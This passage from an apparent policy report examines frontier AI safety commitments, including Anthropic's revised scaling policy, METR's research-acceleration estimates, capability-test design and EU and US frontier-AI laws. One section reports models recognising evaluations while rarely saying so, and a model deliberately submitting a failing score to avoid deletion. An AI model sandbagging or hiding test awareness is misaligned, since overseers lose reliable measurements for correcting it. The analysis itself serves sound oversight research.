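Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds a reason that resembles the gaming of deficits. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky thought impossible in that time without a long pause or something close to it. Staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed could badly damage the company, and Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the capabilities or that the safeguards were on track.

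Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. As the policy's main reviser, he had an interest in making the old version look unworkable. But the admission is more believable because it also casts doubt on the company's earlier assessments.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moves security strong enough to stop government-backed thieves from the company's own plans to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and added two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for the company that are not "hard commitments". In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead.

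Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the default. The old policy started from strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if rivals did not match them. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### Critics disagreed about whether honesty made up for the change

Williams and Freund, writing for the research centre GovAI, at first reacted badly to version 3.0 but later viewed it more favourably. They still thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model in breach of the old promise would have drawn attention from the public and possibly from regulators. A report that admits a high risk but defends the release would probably draw less.

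They saw three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause when necessary, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, but then it would be tempted to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They also suggested commitments Anthropic could easily have added, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it released very capable models.

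Some forum commenters had expected Anthropic to weaken its promises, and were more disappointed that Karnofsky seemed to treat the lack of regulation as someone else's responsibility. Others felt the company had let people believe its promise was firmer than it was. Karnofsky accepts some blame for that impression. He replies that regulators should know companies cannot keep the risks low by themselves, and that it is better to admit this early than at the last moment.

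Critics also asked why Anthropic hadn't kept the old policy until it needed the escape clause. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to admit publicly that its models were dangerous, which might have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky expected nobody to react, because the evidence would still be ambiguous, and expected other companies to learn that they could abandon their promises without consequences. He may be right, but Anthropic removed the clause before his prediction could be tested.

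Karnofsky says the revision took about a year of hard work, in response to the complaint that a promise means little if the company can rewrite it. That effort is a real obstacle, but only inside the company. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest. Nobody outside the company can block a revision the way the German opposition could block a change to the debt brake.

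The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of the new Risk Reports but changed his mind. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had revealed a lot it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He was less impressed by the documents the company filed that October to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he concludes that the company was playing down its willingness to pay for safety and would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

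### Anthropic kept redefining its AI research threshold

The threshold that mattered most in 2026 concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress. If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to make a positive case that it had made the risks acceptably low. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed both the lower level and this requirement.

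Anthropic revised the remaining threshold in April and again in July 2026. Under version 3.4, it can be met in two ways. The first is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. The second way also requires the pace to be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will bring even greater acceleration.

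Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, which together produce a ninefold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled when a single year produces that much.

In its July revision, Anthropic settled a case the earlier wording had left open. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but with them it stays at the old pace. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, without making progress any faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the slowdown and the help from AI might keep cancelling each other out.

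That is a sensible reading of a threshold that is meant to detect runaway progress and that Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the change took effect on 8 July, one week before the assessment date for Anthropic's next Risk Report. There is no evidence that Anthropic made the change to avoid the threshold, though the timing makes it hard for outsiders to be sure, as with Argentina's change of base year for GDP.

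### An estimate of 1.97 fell just short of 2

METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the danger from automated research was very low. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of the company's tests were too easy for its latest models, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

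In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

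In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. So METR's main objection was that the public version made a very close call sound clear.

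METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

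The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. A threshold of 2 is in the middle of that range, so these data cannot show whether Anthropic was above or below it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster.

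People without access to Anthropic's unreleased models could easily have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone might suggest one sudden jump instead of a faster trend. Adding the latest internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. She explains why doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. In Anthropic's example, doubling progress means an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress.

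Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, research labour and experiments matter equally, so making algorithms improve three times as fast without more experiments takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times as much. She raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The two figures are close, but the match depends on rough assumptions and on workers' impressions of their own productivity.

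### Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected

Anthropic's view changed over three securities filings in about two weeks. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, the company admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

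Anthropic announced in the second amendment, on 10 November, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on the company's website.

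A forecast makes sense here because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. The words "or expect" let Anthropic act before the evidence was conclusive, an improvement on the American bank rules that took effect only after capital fell. But a forecast is harder to check. Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

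Under the decision, Anthropic must research ambitious new ways to secure its systems, keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those records for threats. It must assess its models' behaviour systematically and become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It must report on its progress and have at least one independent expert review the report. The policy itself sets no deadlines for these projects, and Anthropic had already planned several of them in its Roadmap.

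Crossing the threshold does not by itself require a pause. Anthropic must delay development or deployment in only two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

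Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will rarely have this evidence, as it largely admits. The two cases also don't cover the situation that worried Anthropic most, in which careless rivals are close behind, so the policy does not require it to wait then.

### The training delay of 30 November was a choice

Twenty days after the determination, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, so that Anthropic could improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued.

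The delay was probably connected to the acceleration, but the threshold did not require it. The policy's list of projects does not include a pause, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Since April, the policy had stated that Anthropic might pause even when neither competitor case applied, and the November delay is consistent with that provision.

Amodei also stopped the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into capabilities.

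These steps suggest that Anthropic would sometimes slow down alone, though perhaps not by much. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind also acted before they were certain

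OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two main capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, while a model rated Critical also needs them during development. The framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

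In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risks. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but it applied the safeguards anyway and released the agent. It did the same for hacking in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. As with Anthropic's ASL-3, the safeguards were demanding but did not prevent a release, which made it easier to be cautious.

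OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 had a different origin. On 18 August it announced that it would pause some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, in response to a research model gaining limited internet access. The September pause did not depend on a new capability rating. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

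Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels that concern it most, to give itself time to prepare. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking in June 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached one for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that August. The company tested further and worked on safeguards, without concluding that either model had reached the full capability level. Reaching an alert threshold commits the company to little, so it has less reason to deny reaching one, but the hardest decision is left for later.

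The table sorts these events by what happened to the commitment. A commitment "fired" if the developer declared that it had reached the threshold, and "fired as a precaution" if the developer applied the safeguards without being sure it had reached the threshold.

| Event | Result | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's self-copying threshold, October 2024 | Rewritten | Replaced automatic safeguards with more testing |
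| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Fired as a precaution | Added filters and security, then released the model |
| Google DeepMind's alerts, June and August 2025 | Fired | Tested further and prepared safeguards |
| OpenAI's High ratings, July 2025 and February 2026 | Fired as a precaution | Added safeguards and released the models |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Rewritten | Replaced it with plans, reports and two conditional delays |
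| Anthropic's research threshold, August 2026 | Disputed | Reported that it had not reached a factor of 2 |
| Anthropic's research threshold, November 2026 | Fired | Declared it met and began assessing the implications |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Outside the framework | Stopped some training for up to two weeks |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Outside the framework | Postponed pretraining by at least six weeks |

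None of the commitments that were triggered stopped a developer from training or releasing a model. When training did stop, the company's leaders decided when to stop and how long to wait. Anthropic's original promise might have led to a longer pause, but the company withdrew it nearly nine months before declaring that it had met its research threshold.

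## Can a capability test carry a binding obligation?

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both applied safeguards without proof that their models had reached the relevant threshold, because their tests could not settle the question. An official price index produces one figure by a published method, but the result of a capability test depends on which tasks the testers choose, how hard they try and possibly whether the model recognises the test.

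### How testers build a capability test

A capability test starts from a threat, such as a criminal taking over a company's computer network. Testers cannot let a model attack a real company, so they choose tasks that stand in for the threat. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested successive models on a simulated company network where a full takeover requires 32 steps.

The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which developers call elicitation. They may give it software tools, repeated attempts and many tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Finally, they need a pass mark. For this network, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes requiring stronger safeguards if a model completes the whole attack even once within a number of attempts fixed in advance, each using up to 100 million tokens.

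Developers have mostly argued that their models are safe because the models fail capability tests. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, calls this an "inability argument". It works only if testers keep making the tasks harder until the model fails, which establishes an upper limit on its ability. Painter, METR's policy director, warns that companies can easily present a looser exploration of what a model can do as if it had established that limit.

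### Easy tests stop working before decisive ones finish

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). When models scored below experts on such benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), companies could use the results to help rule out danger. A score above the experts' does not prove that a model is dangerous, but it can't help rule out danger either. In hacking, the best models score about 93 percent on the Cybench benchmark, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

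Trials with people are more direct. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models without their misuse filters, while the others had only the internet. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

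In the AI group, 69 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. They had expected far more people to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks, so it could not rule out a substantial effect.

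The trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The results came out in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide which safeguards to apply to Claude Opus 4.

### Testers who try harder get higher scores

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on the simulated company network by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never completes the attack within 100 million tokens might do so with a billion. A developer that wants a low score can end the test sooner, which is much easier than falsifying a result.

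Ordinary users may also get less out of a model than it can offer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it. Yet the models often did better alone than novices did with them. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, so a more practised group might have done better.

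The two studies used models of roughly the same generation. A trigger based on the computer tasks would have fired, while one based on completing the laboratory work would not have. The laboratory trial is closer to the threat, but it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It also did not require participants to join the steps into one project.

### Some models recognise tests and can underperform

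The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites a UK government test in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being evaluated in 80 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent, so testers who rely on the model's own statements would usually miss that it had recognised the test.

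Recognising a test lowers the score only if the model then holds back. IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models could underperform when prompted to, but that it had no evidence yet of them doing so spontaneously. The two findings may be compatible, since the first model had a reason to fail: it faced deletion.

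The mere possibility that a model underperformed makes a close result harder to interpret. In Anthropic's trials with biology experts, help from Opus 4 raised their scores on written laboratory plans by a factor of 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. (METR's 1.97 for the speed of Anthropic's research is an unrelated figure.) Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that the decline may be due to chance, since the samples were small, but that Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the trial and performed below its ability.

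### Developers set thresholds for different things

OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model is likely to cause. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, and an outsider could not tell which company was being more careful.

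For biological weapons, the three largest developers all set their lower threshold at substantial help for people without advanced training or resources. But in April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model crossed Anthropic's lower threshold. It also conceded that its higher threshold, read literally, covered help that "many models already" gave. Anthropic did not count that threshold as crossed, because it thought the wording did not describe the risk it had meant.

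*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* looks for minimum standards that could apply to every company. It proposes the simulated network as the minimum for hacking. It finds no usable minimum for biological weapons, because no existing test is at once hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and able to cover the whole path from idea to attack.

For automated AI research, the proposed minimum is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. This reconciles OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for "several months". Anthropic's, from spring 2026, is twice the normal rate, which the paper interprets as lasting a year. Doubling the rate for a year produces one extra year of progress, and so does five times the rate for three months, which fits 15 months of progress into three.

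Anthropic's Mythos Preview did not reach the common minimum under this formula. The company's capability index rose 16 points in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year, which is 2.7 times the rate of 16.4 points a year between two earlier models. METR's later estimate of about 2 for Anthropic would also fall short. Companies may find it easy to agree on a standard that fits all of their wordings because it takes so long to apply.

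### No single indicator is both fast and reliable

Regulators have treated the computing power used in training as a stand-in for danger, as the EU does in its AI Act. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also lists a US order that required reporting at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers can measure training computing power early and cheaply, but Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power as it answers. Two models with the same initial training could therefore have very different capabilities.

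Expert judgment can cover threats that nobody can test safely, but it is hard to check. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on the best way to model AI risks, and identifies getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as a further difficulty. There are also very few past biological attacks to help correct a bad estimate.

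The table compares these two indicators with benchmarks and human trials. The dollar figures come from METR, and the other entries are broad judgments.

| Indicator | Link to real danger | Speed | Cost | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computing power | Weak | Available before training ends | Very low | Move computing power to later stages |
| Benchmark scores | Fair until models reach the top | Days | $0.4–2.9 million to create, little to repeat | Make little effort to draw out ability |
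| Trials with people | Closest, but only for the threat tested | Months, plus preparation | About $1.9 million | Run a trial too small to detect an effect |
| Expert judgment | Uncertain | Days to weeks | Low to moderate | Choose sympathetic experts |

METR suggests combining two of them, running benchmarks on each new model and a large human trial about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean. This would cost little compared with building a frontier model. It would work only if a developer could still tighten its safeguards after release, which is impossible once it has published the model's weights. Results also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change a model or the software around it.

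### A lower trigger misses less but raises more false alarms

Chance alone can decide a close result. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 3 to 56 percent. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time would fail all ten attempts about 11 percent of the time, and the proposed trigger would then miss it.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at level 70 on a 100-point capability scale. A test measures a model's true level with normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of scores are within 10 points of the true level. Of 100 models, 10 are dangerous, with a true level of 70, and 90 are safe, with a true level of 50. Safeguards are required if a model's score reaches the trigger point.

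| Trigger point | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm for a safe model | Expected result for 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 2% | 5 missed, 2 false alarms |
| 55 | 7% | 31% | 0.7 missed, 28 false alarms |

A trigger set at the danger level misses half of the models that have just become dangerous. Lowering it to 55 catches about four more of them and causes about 26 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. That is surely true for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, provided the safeguard is something like a filter.

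The errors real tests make may mostly be failures to detect abilities that are present. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models tests that can miss an ability but never find one that is absent. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold is 1 − e<sup>−rd</sup>, where r is the sensitivity per point and d is how many points past the threshold the model is. With r at 0.1, the chance is zero at the threshold, 63 percent at 10 points past it and 86 percent at 20. Under these assumptions, a trigger placed exactly at the danger level always fires late.

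### Safeguards have to be under way before the danger arrives

Suppose the true level of a developer's best model rises by 2 points a month, safeguards take six months to build, and testing and deciding take another two. The developer then has to begin eight months before the level reaches 70, when it is 70 − (2 × 8), or 54. If the level rises by 3 points a month, the developer has to begin at 46.

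Because the test is noisy, the trigger for starting work has to be set lower still. A trigger at 54 would fire for a model at that level only half the time. To fire 95 percent of the time for that model, it would have to be about 16 points lower, at 38. Many models would set it off long before they were dangerous, but the developer would only have to start work. METR likewise separates when to start developing safeguards from when they must be working reliably.

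Capabilities have recently grown fast enough to make this a practical problem. On the simulated company network, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 of the 32 steps and never completed the attack in 15 attempts. Less than five months later, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in six of ten attempts. A developer that needed six months to build safeguards would have had to start before Opus 4.5 came out to have them ready for Mythos Preview.

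### When a developer has to act because it cannot rule out danger

The two trigger points in the example place the burden of proof differently. With a trigger at 70, the developer acts only once the score suggests that the model is dangerous, while with a trigger at 55 it acts unless the score is so low that a dangerous model would rarely produce it. Anthropic and OpenAI took the second approach when they adopted precautionary safeguards in 2025.

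The laboratory trial partly tests Anthropic's decision, since its participants could use Opus 4 without the filters. The low completion rate suggests that the safeguards may have been unnecessary, at least for novices working in a laboratory. But the trial was too weak to establish this, and if Anthropic had waited for the results before adding the safeguards, Opus 4 would have been in use for nine months without the extra protection.

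False alarms still do harm, because engineers spend months on safeguards that a model may not need and filters block some legitimate scientific questions. METR expects early use to reduce these mistaken refusals, because developers can use testing and customers' complaints to improve the filters.

When a test becomes too easy, every new model scores near the top and a developer cannot rule out danger for any of them, so the trigger fires every time and the safeguards become a permanent requirement. Developers have accepted this when the safeguard is a filter or better security. If the consequence were a pause, the same test would stop every new model, including the safe ones, and a company would have a strong reason to abandon the rule. A binding duty to pause therefore needs a test that distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones much more reliably, and no such test exists yet for biological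 weapons.

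## Which AI triggers are already law, and how have they behaved?

Legislators have mostly tied AI duties to quantities that are easier to measure than capabilities, such as the computing power used in training and the developer's revenue. The main European and American laws on frontier models require developers to test models, report on them and publish safety frameworks, but mostly let developers choose their own capability thresholds. None of these laws makes a developer pause when a model reaches a stated level of capability.

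### The EU presumes that very large models pose systemic risk

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training operations are commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just over the threshold.

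The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the computing-power threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model's particular characteristics make it an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained this power only in August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge yet.

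A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers who sign it must define "systemic risk tiers" based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be above anything their current models can do, and they must estimate when they will pass the highest one. They also choose "trigger points", such as amounts of training computing power, at which they will run additional, lighter tests. The Code requires every framework to cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it leaves developers to set the tiers.

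### Three American states use the same thresholds

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. All three cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU figure. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, shows that this total includes training done after the initial run. A model initially trained with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cross the threshold if reinforcement learning added 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

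The heaviest duties apply only to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory that has not started selling anything would be exempt, no matter how capable its model is.

In California, these large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds and which safeguards it applies, but the law does not specify the thresholds or the safeguards. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and report to the state on risks from internal use, normally every three months. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

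| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| First official recommendations on updating the law | By January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

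The Illinois penalties and update date come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed.

The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such ban. It does bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers the company's ownership and contacts, not the model's safety. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead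 of $30 million.

### Changing an American threshold usually takes a new law

A fixed threshold can gradually stop serving its purpose, as the point limits on American stock exchanges did. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 would probably be far less capable than the best models of the time.

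*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised policymakers to prepare to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. California followed this advice only in part. Each year its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, considering whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this, but the legislature must pass any change. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold or add other indicators itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects in time.

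A threshold that officials can change quickly may also be removed quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The state laws use the same figure but are harder to remove. A December 2025 executive order targeted state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them would generally take an act of Congress.

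### Enforcing a company's own promises can discourage strong ones

Before SB 53, a developer that violated its framework mainly risked embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can sue it. But the law penalises a developer for breaking its promises, not for promising too little. A company that promises twelve tests before each release and runs eleven has broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate" testing and runs four probably has not.

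*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Most companies hedged their commitments to major steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate." According to the study, it is also legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework under SB 53.

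SB 53 gives the companies a reason to keep those frameworks vague, but it did not cause the vagueness, because they wrote the frameworks before it took effect. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, though it did not list the law among its three main reasons.

SB 53 discourages developers from weakening their rules in two ways. They must publish any important change with a justification, and they must not make misleading statements about whether they comply. But they have 30 days to publish the change, so a company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model and explain itself afterwards. The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that can face it. The EU's maximum fine, by contrast, rises with turnover.

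Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors can see unredacted documents, and developers may not tie auditors' pay to the result. The audits should make broken promises easier to find, but the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework was strong enough. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and want policymakers to explore other ways of paying for audits.

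### A watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking, and its framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

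According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model could not, but it had no definitive test and relied on proxy tests and expert judgment. It also called its framework's wording "ambiguous". Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but it is unsettled whether they would treat a safety framework the same way.

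The watchdog made another accusation in September, which is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law, and in it promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four risks, including loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no such tiers in the reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

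OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework instead, and rated Astra Critical, the highest level, for hacking. But the Midas Project says the older framework does not cover loss of control. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires it to publish summaries of its assessments.

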